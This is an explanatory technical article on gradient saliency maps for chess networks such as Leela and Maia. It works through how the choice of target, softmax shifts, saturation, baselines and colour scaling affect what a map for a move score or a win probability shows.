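# Gradient saliency maps for game-playing agents: explaining a chosen move and a win estimate on the same position

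## Game-playing networks with two outputs, and what a saliency map is

A gradient saliency map is a picture of how sensitive one output of a neural network is to each part of its input. A neural network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts using examples. Researchers first drew saliency maps for networks that classify photographs, and later for networks that play games. On a chessboard, the map colours the squares. A strong colour means that a slight change in the numbers describing that square would change the output a lot.

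Many game-playing networks compute two outputs from a position, a score for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Each output can have its own saliency map, so a single position can give one map for the highest-scoring move and another for the win estimate. People tend to read these maps as the agent's reasons. How far that is justified depends on facts the maps don't show, such as what the network's outputs mean and what its designers trained it on.

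### The policy head and the value head

The best-known network of this kind belongs to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Given only the rules, AlphaZero started from random play and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind kept the program closed, so outside researchers often use Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source engine that follows the same method.

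According to Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology*, a Leela network consists of a body and several heads. The body is a stack of layers that turns the position into an internal description, which every head uses as input. The policy head scores every possible move, and the value head estimates the outcome of the game. Another head predicts how many moves remain. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave credit this head with making training more stable in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, but the saliency maps don't use it.

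The raw scores from the policy head are called logits. Leela's policy head produces 1,858 of them, one for each way a piece could travel from one square to another, with promotions counted separately. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it has no unit. To turn logits into probabilities the program applies the softmax function, which gives move i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)),

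where z₁ to zₙ are the logits of the n legal moves. (The program drops the illegal moves first.) Take a position with three legal moves and logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits count. It also follows that a move can become more probable without any change in its own logit, if the logits of its rivals fall.

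AlphaZero's value head outputs a single number between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. In 2019, Leela's developers replaced this number with three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss for the side to move, which also come out of a softmax. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains the change by noting that a single number has to count a draw as half a win, so it cannot distinguish a near-certain draw from a position that either side could well win. The post compares two drawn games from the same championship match between engines. In one, Leela's draw probability stayed below a half up to move 50, while in the other its output indicated a near-certain draw from early on.

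A sample readout in the same post gives probabilities of 0.395 for a win, 0.324 for a draw and 0.281 for a loss. The simplest way to reduce these to a single number is to subtract the loss probability from the win probability, which gives 0.114. A position with a 0.114 probability of a win, a 0.886 probability of a draw and no chance of a loss would give the same result. Anyone who draws a saliency map for the value head therefore has to choose a quantity, such as the win probability or the difference, and the maps for different quantities may not match.

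A value head's probabilities are also best understood as forecasts for games like those in its training data, because the network learns them from the results of those games. Strong engines often draw with each other. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) puts the draw probability of strong recent networks at about 58 percent for the starting position, and describes a correction that users can apply when the players are weaker or unequal.

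### The input: 112 planes

A program has to write a position as numbers before a network can process it. Leela's classic format stacks 112 input planes, each an 8 by 8 grid with one number per square, for a total of 7,168 numbers.

Thirteen planes describe one board position. Six mark the pieces of the side to move, with one plane each for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and the king. Each of these planes holds a 1 wherever its type of piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Six more do the same for the opponent's pieces, and the thirteenth is all ones if the position has occurred before. Goudet, Joshi and Cazenave explain in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Specific Kernels for Computer Chess* that the format repeats this block for the seven preceding positions, so the eight positions take up 104 planes.

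The remaining eight planes appear in the source code of lczerolens, an open-source Python library for examining Leela networks. Four planes record castling rights, one for each side and each wing. One is filled with ones if Black is to move. Another repeats the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move on all 64 squares. The last two carry no information about the game because the code leaves one at zero and fills the other with ones.

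The planes represent pieces as belonging to the side to move or its opponent, not to White or Black. When Black is to move, the code flips the board from top to bottom so that the player's own pawns always advance in the same direction. A map computed on a flipped board needs to be flipped back before it is laid over an ordinary diagram. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly different format for AlphaZero, in which the board is flipped both vertically and horizontally. The drawing function in lczerolens has a separate setting for each convention, and the wrong setting would put colours on the wrong side of the board.

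A chess puzzle usually comes as a diagram without the earlier moves needed to fill the history planes. The library lets a user either copy the current position into all eight slots or leave the seven older slots at zero. These options give the network different inputs for the same diagram, so its outputs and their maps may differ.

### The network's first guess and the move after search

In normal play, AlphaZero and Leela use the network to guide a search through possible continuations before choosing a move, so the move they play may not be the one with the highest logit. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens the policy output to a "first glance" at the board, which the search then refines.

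Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the procedure. The program builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. On each pass it walks down the tree from the root, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, P is the move's probability from the policy head, N is the number of earlier visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position where the move is played, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it, stores the policy probabilities, and uses the value estimate to update the averages along the path back to the root. At first the policy probabilities largely determine where the search goes. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the averages become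 the main influence. When the time or the budget of passes runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The policy head's top move often differs from the move chosen after search. Goudet and his co-authors trained fairly small networks on games that Leela had played against itself. Depending on the architecture, the policy head's top move matched the top move from Leela's search in 36 to 43 percent of positions. The searches used Leela's own networks, so the gap reflects differences between networks as well as the effect of search. A good policy head is still a strong player by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that a recent Leela network playing without search has a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a large free chess site.

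The distinction matters for saliency maps because a map describes one run of the network on one position. In the AlphaZero training that McGrath and colleagues describe, the program ran 800 passes of search for each move, and most of those passes evaluated other positions. A map of the root position leaves out those other evaluations. It can help explain the network's first guess, but it can help explain the searched move only to the extent that the guess steered the search.

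### Derivatives and the map

A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of change in one input, for a small change. Suppose the network gives a win probability of 0.600, and the entry for "own rook on e1" is 0 because the square is empty. Raising that entry to 0.01 and leaving the other 7,167 numbers unchanged raises the win probability to 0.602. The derivative is therefore about 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. A negative derivative means that the output falls as the entry rises.

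Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the weight changes during training, gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input in a single backward pass, so in practice nobody has to nudge the inputs one by one. These derivatives form the gradient, and the saliency map is a picture of them. Each square of a chessboard has 112 derivatives but can show only one colour, so whoever draws the map must decide which planes to include and how to combine their derivatives.

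The method comes from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that scores photographs for 1,000 kinds of object and ranked each pixel in a photograph by the size of the derivative of one score with respect to that pixel. They reasoned that the highest-ranked pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and that they would tend to lie on the object. They also noted that earlier work on Bayesian classifiers had used a similar technique.

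This reasoning fits chess less well than photographs, because a slightly brighter pixel still leaves a photograph, but no legal position contains a hundredth of a rook. The derivative describes the network's behavior at inputs very close to the real position, on which the network was never trained. Networks are also far from linear, so the true effect of adding or removing a piece can be larger or smaller than the derivative, or have the opposite sign. A derivative of 0.2 would mean that adding the whole rook adds 0.2 to the win probability only if the output were a linear function of the input.

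### The Maia networks and whose move it is

*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), which presents a software library for interpretability research, has the clearest published example of the two maps side by side. The example uses maia-1900, a chess network with a policy head and a win-draw-lose head on a shared trunk of six blocks. Poupart describes the network as trained with the AlphaZero algorithm, but the paper that introduced the Maia networks describes their training differently.

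In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) aimed to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes. They kept the general design of AlphaZero's network but replaced self-play with training on human games from Lichess. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine bands from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network, called Maia, on 12 million games from each band. The mean rating on the site was then 1525. The policy head learned to predict the human's next move, and the value head learned to predict whether the player to move would win. A later paper on the same task, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), also describes Maia as a network derived from AlphaZero but trained on human games without tree search. Poupart's description therefore fits Maia's architecture but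 not its training.

On games between players in the 1900 band, maia-1900 predicted 52.9 percent of the moves. The best version of Leela in the comparison predicted 46.0 percent, and the best setting of Stockfish, a conventional engine, predicted 41.1 percent, though both are built to play much stronger chess. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders in almost every comparison. Adding a small amount of search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left search out. Giving the network the previous twelve half-moves raised accuracy by about 3 points, which suggests that the history planes affect its output. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with one model and predicts human moves more accurately.

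The supplement to the original Maia paper describes a value head that outputs a single number, but Poupart describes three probabilities and draws a map for one of them. Presumably the network file that Poupart loaded has the three-way output, because a single-number head would have no separate win probability to map.

The top-scoring move is in one sense the agent's own choice, since three of the Maia networks play on Lichess as bots and make the move with the highest score. But the score is a forecast of what other people would play. If players rated around 1900 regularly fall for a certain trap, training raises the logit of the losing move. A saliency map of a move's logit therefore concerns why the network predicts that a human will play the move, not why the move is good. In a position with one obvious winning move, the two reasons will tend to coincide, and the map cannot be used to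 tell them apart.

The two heads also relate to each other differently in Leela and Maia. Leela's policy head learns to match the results of searches guided by the value head, so moves with high scores tend to lead to positions that the value head rates well. Maia's training lacks this link because its policy head learned what people played and its value head learned how their games ended. A move can therefore score highly because it is popular, even where it lowers the chance of winning.

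## Computing the gradient of a move score and of a win probability

The same computation produces both maps. A program runs the network forward on the position and keeps the intermediate results of every layer. The user picks one number to explain, called the scalar target, such as the logit of the top move or the win probability. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to compute the gradient of that number with respect to the 7,168 inputs.

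The hard part is choosing which number to differentiate, because several could represent "the network's move" and their maps can disagree about which squares matter. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) begin their reporting checklist by saying that authors should state whether they explained a logit, a probability or some other quantity. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), current methods generally leave the distinction between logits and probabilities unclear.

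### The backward pass through a shared trunk

The backward pass applies the chain rule one layer at a time. It starts at the target with the value 1, the derivative of the target with respect to itself, and multiplies by the same weights the forward pass used. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The backward pass leaves the derivative unchanged at each ReLU whose input was positive and sets it to zero at the others.

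TDHook's *Chess Value Saliency*, a tutorial for Poupart's software library, carries out these steps on a chess position. For the move map it takes the largest logit from the policy head as the target, and for the value map it takes the win probability. (The tutorial looks for the largest of all the logits, while the figure in Poupart's paper uses the best legal move. The targets are the same unless an illegal move has the highest logit.)

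Both backward passes go through the trunk that the two heads share. Write h₁ to h_m for the numbers that the trunk passes to the heads, z_a for the logit of move a, and p_w for the win probability. For any input x_i, the chain rule gives

∂z_a/∂x_i = Σ_k (∂z_a/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂x_i)

∂p_w/∂x_i = Σ_k (∂p_w/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂x_i).

The factors ∂h_k/∂x_i are the same in both lines, so the maps are somewhat similar by construction. Both maps are zero at an input that doesn't affect the trunk, and both tend to be bright at an input that strongly changes many of the trunk's values.

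The same input can dominate both maps even when the heads use different parts of the trunk. Suppose the trunk computes h₁ = 5x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 5x₁ + x₃, the move's logit equals h₁, and the value output equals h₂. The maps are then (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and x₁ dominates both. If the value output were −h₂ instead, its map would be (−5, 0, −1), and x₁ would still dominate, but in the opposite colour.

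Two maps that highlight the same pieces are therefore weak evidence that the same features of the position explain both the move's score and the win estimate. A map for the logit of a poor move in the same position would help show how much of the similarity comes from the trunk alone. Poupart also trains an agent to balance a double pendulum, and the issue doesn't arise there because the policy and value networks are separate, so their gradients have no common factors.

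### Three targets for a move

From here on, ∇F stands for the gradient of F. The simplest target for a move is its logit, and the map is ∇z_a.

Another is the logarithm of the move's probability. From the softmax formula,

log p_a = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b),

where b runs over all the legal moves, including a. Differentiating the last term gives each ∇z_b a weight of exp(z_b) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just p_b. The result is

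∇log p_a = ∇z_a − Σ_b p_b ∇z_b.

The gradient of the log-probability of move *a* is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient of the legal moves, weighted by their probabilities. An input gets a positive value only if increasing it favors *a* more than the average move.

A user can also ask why the network rates move a above a particular rival b. The natural target is then the logit difference z_a − z_b, which equals log(p_a/p_b). Its map, ∇z_a − ∇z_b, shows which inputs shift the odds between the two moves.

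To see how these targets differ, take a policy with three legal moves and three input features, all equal to 1:

z_A = 2x₁ + 3x₂

z_B = 3x₂ + x₃

z_C = 3x₂

The logits are 5, 4 and 3, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maps for move A are as follows.

| Target | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, z_A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Log-probability, log p_A | 0.67 | 0 | −0.24 |
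| Difference, z_A − z_B | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference, z_A − z_C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, p_A | 0.45 | 0 | −0.16 |

Feature x₂ is the brightest in the logit map and absent from all the other maps. It raises every move's logit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between moves. Feature x₃ is blank in the logit map because it doesn't appear in the formula for z_A, but it makes move A less probable by raising move B's logit.

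The last row of the table follows from ∇p_a = p_a ∇log p_a. The probability and log-probability maps have the same pattern because they differ only by the positive factor p_a. Scaling the maps for display, described in the next section, removes this difference. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared these targets on an image classifier, using methods that take gradients at an inner layer, and with few exceptions saw no noticeable difference. They also point out that the log-probability is directly linked to training. When a network learns to predict a player's move, the usual loss is −log p_a, so the log-probability map is the negative gradient of that loss.

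A chess move is a choice among alternatives, so whatever weakens the alternatives is part of the explanation. SARFA, a method covered later that removes pieces from the board, uses a related idea called specificity. The plain logit leaves out the alternatives, which makes sense for someone who wants to know what a network associates with dogs. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question.

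For a different attribution method, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed using logits but subtracting the mean contribution to all classes. Applied to gradients, this gives (1.33, 0, −0.33) for move A, so x₂ again gets zero. In chess, a plain mean gives thirty hopeless moves together thirty times the weight of the one serious rival. The gradient of the log-probability instead weights each rival by the probability the network assigns it.

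### Adding the same amount to every logit

The problem with x₂ arises because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding any function g of the input to every logit, so that z′_b = z_b + g(x), leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the logit map from ∇z_a to ∇z_a + ∇g.

In the example, adding 10x₃ to every logit changes the map of z_A from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 10), and subtracting 3x₂ from every logit instead changes it to (2, 0, 0). The policy is identical in all three cases. The log-probability map doesn't change either, because the weights p_b sum to one, so ∇g cancels. It also cancels in the difference between two logits.

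In the extreme case where a chess player has only one legal move, that move has a probability of 1 whatever its logit is, so the log-probability map is zero everywhere. The logit map can still highlight many squares.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same quantity to all the logits of VGG19, an image classifier. The quantity was ten times the total activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. This left the output probabilities the same for every image. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines the activity of an inner layer with the gradients at that layer. The heatmaps computed from logits moved to the top left corner of the picture, whether the target class was a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities didn't change.

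They also showed that further training would not remove the alteration. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added quantity is zero. The same holds for a policy head trained through a softmax. Two training runs could end with equally good policies but different logit maps, and the loss would give no reason to prefer either map.

Lerma and Lucas altered their network on purpose, so their result doesn't show how much of this happens in unaltered networks. The logit maps of ordinary image classifiers usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) tried to explain why in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They start from the same shift argument and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. They propose treating each logit as the logarithm of a density,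 up to a constant. On this view, ∇z_a shows what would make the input more typical of class a, but little about how the network tells class a from the rest. Maps would then look sensible to the extent that the network has learned, as a side effect of training, what typical members of each class look like.

To test this, they trained four versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second was trained with score matching, which brings the implied density closer to the real distribution of images, and the third with the reverse of that technique, which pushes the density away. The fourth was trained with a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the implied density. They then erased the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy dropped. The maps from the score-matched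 and penalized networks did best, and those from the network with the reversed technique did worst. Maps from the two better networks even identified the unimportant pixels of the ordinary classifier more reliably than its own map did. Both methods lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 78.0 percent to 72.2 percent with score matching and to 76.6 percent with the penalty.

By the same interpretation, a logit map for a chess policy partly shows what positions look like when players choose this kind of move. That could be informative, but it doesn't explain why the network scores that move above another. The shift argument is algebraic and applies to any softmax policy, but the density explanation is an empirical result about photographs and would need to be tested separately on a game-playing network.

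Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools that use logit gradients, and Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities. But in the backdoor benchmark, which uses networks with planted triggers, results for gradient methods varied considerably with the choice of target, and logits gave the stronger localization. This is consistent with the algebra, because a network whose logits happen to have little in common can have a perfectly good logit map. However, the logit map alone can't show whether this is the case. Using the log-probability removes that doubt and takes no more computation.

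### The win probability

A win-draw-lose head ends in a softmax over three logits, z_w, z_d and z_l, so the formula for a probability applies again:

∇p_w = p_w (∇z_w − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k),

where k runs over win, draw and loss. Because the three probabilities sum to one, the terms can be regrouped:

∇p_w = p_w p_d (∇z_w − ∇z_d) + p_w p_l (∇z_w − ∇z_l).

The map of the win probability combines two comparisons, a win against a draw and a win against a loss. In the position from TDHook's tutorial, the network gives probabilities of 0.54 for a win, 0.12 for a draw and 0.34 for a loss. The comparison with a draw has a weight of 0.54 × 0.12 = 0.065, and the comparison with a loss has a weight of 0.54 × 0.34 = 0.184, so the map mostly reflects what separates winning from losing. If the draw and loss probabilities were swapped, the win probability would be the same, but its map would mostly reflect what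 separates winning from drawing.

The tutorial also includes maps for the draw and loss probabilities. The three probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives at every input sum to zero, and any two maps determine the third. When the draw map is faint, the loss map is nearly the win map with its signs reversed, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The usual single-number summary is the win probability minus the loss probability, and its map equals twice the win map plus the draw map.

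The two weights in the regrouped formula add up to p_w(1 − p_w), which is 0.248 at a win probability of 0.54 and 0.020 at 0.98. If a piece shifts both comparisons by the same amount in two positions with these probabilities, its derivative is therefore about thirteen times smaller in the position that is nearly won. This effect is called saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) isolates the same factor and notes that it approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

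The small derivatives are correct, because when the chance of winning is already 98 percent, a slight increase in any input barely raises it. But a reader who takes the map to show what the win depends on could be badly misled. The winning side's queen may have a derivative close to zero even though removing it would put the other side ahead.

Saturation in the final softmax changes the size of the map's values but not their pattern. Dividing the map by p_w(1 − p_w) gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_w/(1 − p_w)), which has the same pattern at that position and isn't shrunk by the saturation. Noise is another problem when gradients are very small. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that for confident predictions, noise left over from training can easily outweigh the gradient of the loss. A map rescaled to fill the colour range would show that noise at full strength.

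Comparisons between positions are affected the most. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this by applying a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to x₁ + x₂. Their method divides the change in the output among the inputs. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, x₁ gets a credit of 0.5. With both at 100, each gets only 0.25, although x₁ now contributes twice as much to the sum. They recommend explaining the number before the final squashing function. For a win-draw-lose head, however, the shift argument applies to the three logits just as it does to the move scores. The difference z_w − z_l avoids both problems, although it leaves out the draw. Adding a common function to the logits doesn't change the difference, and it doesn't flatten out as the win becomes certain.

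Policy maps fade in a similar way when the chosen move is very likely. The log-probability formula can also be written as ∇log p_a = Σ_b p_b (∇z_a − ∇z_b), where the weights of the other moves sum to 1 − p_a, so an obvious recapture to which the network assigns 99 percent probability will have a very faint map.

Older networks of the AlphaZero type have a single value output between −1 and 1. The head computes a raw score s and applies the hyperbolic tangent, v = tanh(s), which flattens out at both ends. Its gradient is

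∇v = (1 − v²) ∇s.

The factor is 0.994 at v = 0.08 and 0.078 at v = 0.96. If v is a win probability rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, these values correspond to probabilities of 0.54 and 0.98, and the map again shrinks by a factor of about thirteen. With only one output, there is no softmax and no common shift, so the raw score s is a safe target when the position is nearly decided.

### Pieces that are present and pieces that are absent

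The formulas so far treat every input as a number that can vary smoothly. But every entry in a chess input except the move counter is either 0 or 1, and the meaning of a derivative depends on which value its entry has.

If a rook stands on e1, its entry is 1 and can only drop to 0, so a derivative of 0.2 predicts that losing the rook would lower the output by 0.2. If the square is empty, as in the earlier example, the same derivative predicts that adding a rook would raise the output by 0.2. The brightness of an empty square therefore reflects the predicted effect of adding a piece there.

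Most of the values in a map refer to pieces that are not on the board. The twelve piece planes of the current position have 768 entries, and at most 32 of them are 1. TDHook's tutorial colours the board using only the plane for the knights of the side to move. That side has one knight in the tutorial's position, so 63 of the 64 colours refer to knights that are not there. The tutorial describes squares with positive values as increasing the target, which is imprecise for an empty square.

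Combining derivatives gives the predicted effect of more natural changes. The predicted effect of having the rook on e1 instead of e3, with the same side to move, is the derivative for a rook on e1 minus the derivative for a rook on e3. An estimate of the effect of removing a piece should also include its derivatives in the history planes, because otherwise the altered input still shows the piece on the board in earlier positions.

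All these predictions would be exact only for a linear output, and the three-feature example shows how far off they can be even for a simple softmax. The derivative of log p_A with respect to x₁ predicts that setting x₁ to 0 would lower log p_A by 0.67, but the actual drop is 1.14. For x₃, the derivative overestimates the effect of removal, predicting that log p_A would rise by 0.24 when it rises by 0.17. The prediction for p_A itself happens to be closer in this example. Removing x₁ lowers p_A by 0.453, and the predicted drop is 0.445.

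Redundancy causes larger errors. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum up to a maximum of 1. When both inputs are 1, each derivative is zero and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. Such redundancy is common in chess. If either of two rooks can deliver mate, a network that evaluates the position correctly may have derivatives near zero for both, and removing one piece at a time would also fail to show that they matter.

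### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Two common variants try to turn the derivative into something closer to a contribution. Gradient times input, which an early version of Shrikumar's work introduced under the title *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

a_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i.

On the piece planes, multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the derivative where the entry is 1 and removes it where the entry is 0, so the map shows the pieces on the board and leaves empty squares blank. Each remaining value estimates how much the output would fall if that piece were removed. The estimate is still linear, and a piece with a zero derivative still gets a value of zero.

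The blank squares result from the convention of coding an absent piece as 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for recognizing handwritten digits that compute the same function, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but their gradient-times-input maps differ. If a chess program coded an absent piece as −1 and a present piece as 0, gradient times input would leave every piece on the board blank and colour only absent pieces.

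The planes that don't describe pieces also need care. The half-move counter is 14 in the tutorial's position, so gradient times input multiplies the 64 derivatives of its plane by 14. The derivatives of the constant plane of ones are unchanged, and they add to every square's total if the map sums over all planes.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses the flat regions. They give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On the level part the gradient is zero, even though the input accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that represents the absence of the input, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and average the gradient along the way:

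IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The values add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the total is close to this difference.

In the three-feature example, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives about (0.99, 0, −0.30) for log p_A. These sum to 0.69, the difference between log p_A at the input and its baseline value of log(1/3). The value for x₁ is 0.67 by the gradient, 0.99 by integrated gradients and 1.14 by removal, and all three are correct because the methods measure slightly different things.

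*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested these methods on sequence-processing networks whose units flatten out like tanh. As the units became more saturated, accuracy rose from 90.1 to 100 percent, and the share of blank heatmaps rose from 0.2 to 99.8 percent. Integrated gradients resisted saturation much better than gradient times input. The gradient of a value head may likewise become less informative as its outputs become more decisive.

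Averaging the gradient along a path also loses information. Suppose a position has two pieces, x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the corresponding piece is present and 0 when it is absent, and F is 1 if the position is winning and 0 otherwise. Then F = x₁x₂ if the win needs both pieces, and F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ if either piece is enough. Averaging along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each piece 1/2 in both cases, so the averages don't show whether the win needs both pieces or only one.

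| | Gradient for each piece | Effect of removing one piece | Integrated gradients for each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces needed | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Either piece enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients finds the redundant pieces that the gradient misses, but it gives the same map whether or not losing a piece would throw away the win, a difference that matters to a player.

The result also depends on the baseline, and chess has no obvious one. TDHook's *Getting Started* uses all zeros in its example, and Sundararajan and colleagues did the same for a chemistry network whose atoms were coded with zeros and ones. In chess, all zeros means an empty board, without even kings. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, but nothing in training determines what win probability a network gives to an empty board. Points along the path are just as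 strange. Halfway along, every piece is present at half strength. Sarpong and Commey object to zero baselines in general because the early part of the path can lie outside the training data, where nothing constrains the gradients. An all-zero baseline also sets the constant plane of ones to zero, so that plane receives part of the attribution. Keeping the non-piece planes at their real values would prevent that.

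The baseline can also be a real position, such as the starting position, or one can average over many positions from actual games, which Sarpong and Commey describe as expected gradients. Either choice changes what the map measures. With the starting position as the baseline, a rook that has never left a1 gets zero however important it is, because x_i − x′_i is zero. A square that a piece has left can receive a nonzero value even though it is now empty.

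Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For a single piece, a sensible baseline is the same position without it. If only that piece's entry differs between the baseline x′ and the input x, then by completeness the entry's attribution equals F(x) − F(x′). This difference is the effect of removing the piece, and two forward passes can measure it without gradients.

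## Scaling the numbers so that colours can be compared

The program must turn the derivatives into colours, but the move map gives changes in a logit, while the value map gives changes in a probability. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) mainly present a way to reduce noise in saliency maps of photographs, but they also warn that the choice of colours can greatly affect the impression a map gives.

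### Dividing by the largest absolute value

The published chess maps use absolute-maximum scaling. If a₁ to a₆₄ are the values for the 64 squares, the scaled values are

sᵢ = aᵢ / maxⱼ |aⱼ|.

The drawing function in lczerolens divides all 64 numbers by the largest absolute value among them when the user sets its normalisation option to "abs". It then fixes the limits of the colour scale at −1 and 1, overriding any limits the user has supplied. The colours run from dark blue at −1 through pale yellow at 0 to dark red at 1. The function colours each square and draws a colour bar to go with the board.

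The option is off by default, and the scale then runs from the smallest value in the map to the largest, so pale yellow marks the midpoint rather than zero. In a map with values from −0.01 to 0.03, the midpoint is 0.01, so a square with a derivative of zero would look light blue, as if its value were negative.

Poupart is partly right that absolute-maximum scaling gives the colours of the move map and the win map a shared meaning. In both maps, pale yellow means zero, red means a positive derivative and blue a negative one, and the depth of the colour shows the size of a value as a fraction of the largest in the same map. But the same depth of colour can represent different sizes in the two maps, and the derivatives have different units. Suppose three squares have the following derivatives.

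| Square | Move logit | Scaled | Win probability | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| d5 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| g7 | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.015 | −0.50 |

The same dark red represents 2.4 logits on e1 in the move map and 0.03 of win probability on d5 in the win map. Adding 2.4 to a move's logit multiplies its odds against another move by about 11 if the other move's logit stays the same, while adding 0.03 to the win probability raises it by three percentage points. The maps show that e1 has the strongest effect on the move's logit and half the peak effect on the win probability. But the deeper blue of g7 in the win map doesn't mean that g7 matters more to the win estimate than to the move.

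(Poupart's wording would also fit dividing both maps by a single maximum. But the drawing function takes one map at a time, and the TDHook tutorial calls it separately for each. With a single maximum, the win map in the example would peak at 0.0125 and look blank.)

Derivatives can be unstable even when expressed as fractions of the largest one. Smilkov and colleagues tracked these fractions for one pixel of a photograph while making changes to the photograph too small for a person to notice. The fractions changed considerably, although the network classified every version correctly. If chess networks behave similarly, small differences in shade between two squares mean little.

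### Outliers and nearly flat maps

The largest value sets the scale, so one extreme square can make all the others look faint. If a map has one value of 3.0 and no other value larger than 0.3 in either direction, the other 63 squares are scaled to between −0.1 and 0.1 and appear in shades close to pale yellow. If the extreme value were 0.3 instead, the same 63 values could fill the whole colour range.

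Maps with very small values have the opposite problem. As explained in the previous section, the derivatives of a win probability shrink when the game is nearly decided. If the pieces affect the underlying logits equally in both positions, a map that peaks at 0.03 when the win probability is 0.54 would peak at about 0.0024 when it is 0.98. After scaling, the two maps look identical. This helps a reader who only wants the pattern, but it hides how little the second estimate responds to small changes in the input.

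The lczerolens function skips the division only if the map's largest value is exactly zero, so even a map whose values are all around a millionth gets a dark red or dark blue square.

The TDHook tutorial scales its win, draw and loss maps separately, which makes them hard to compare. Suppose a knight has derivatives of 0.030 for a win, 0.002 for a draw and −0.032 for a loss, and each is the largest in magnitude on its map. Separate scaling colours the knight's square dark red on the win and draw maps and dark blue on the loss map, so the draw map looks as strong as the others.

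### Other ways to scale a map

A common scale would suit those three maps better, because all three are in units of probability. Dividing by 0.032 gives the knight values of 0.94, 0.06 and −1, and makes the draw map visibly faint. In lczerolens, a user can do this by leaving "abs" off and giving all three maps the same limits, −0.032 and 0.032. A common scale also works for comparing one output across several positions to find where it is most sensitive.

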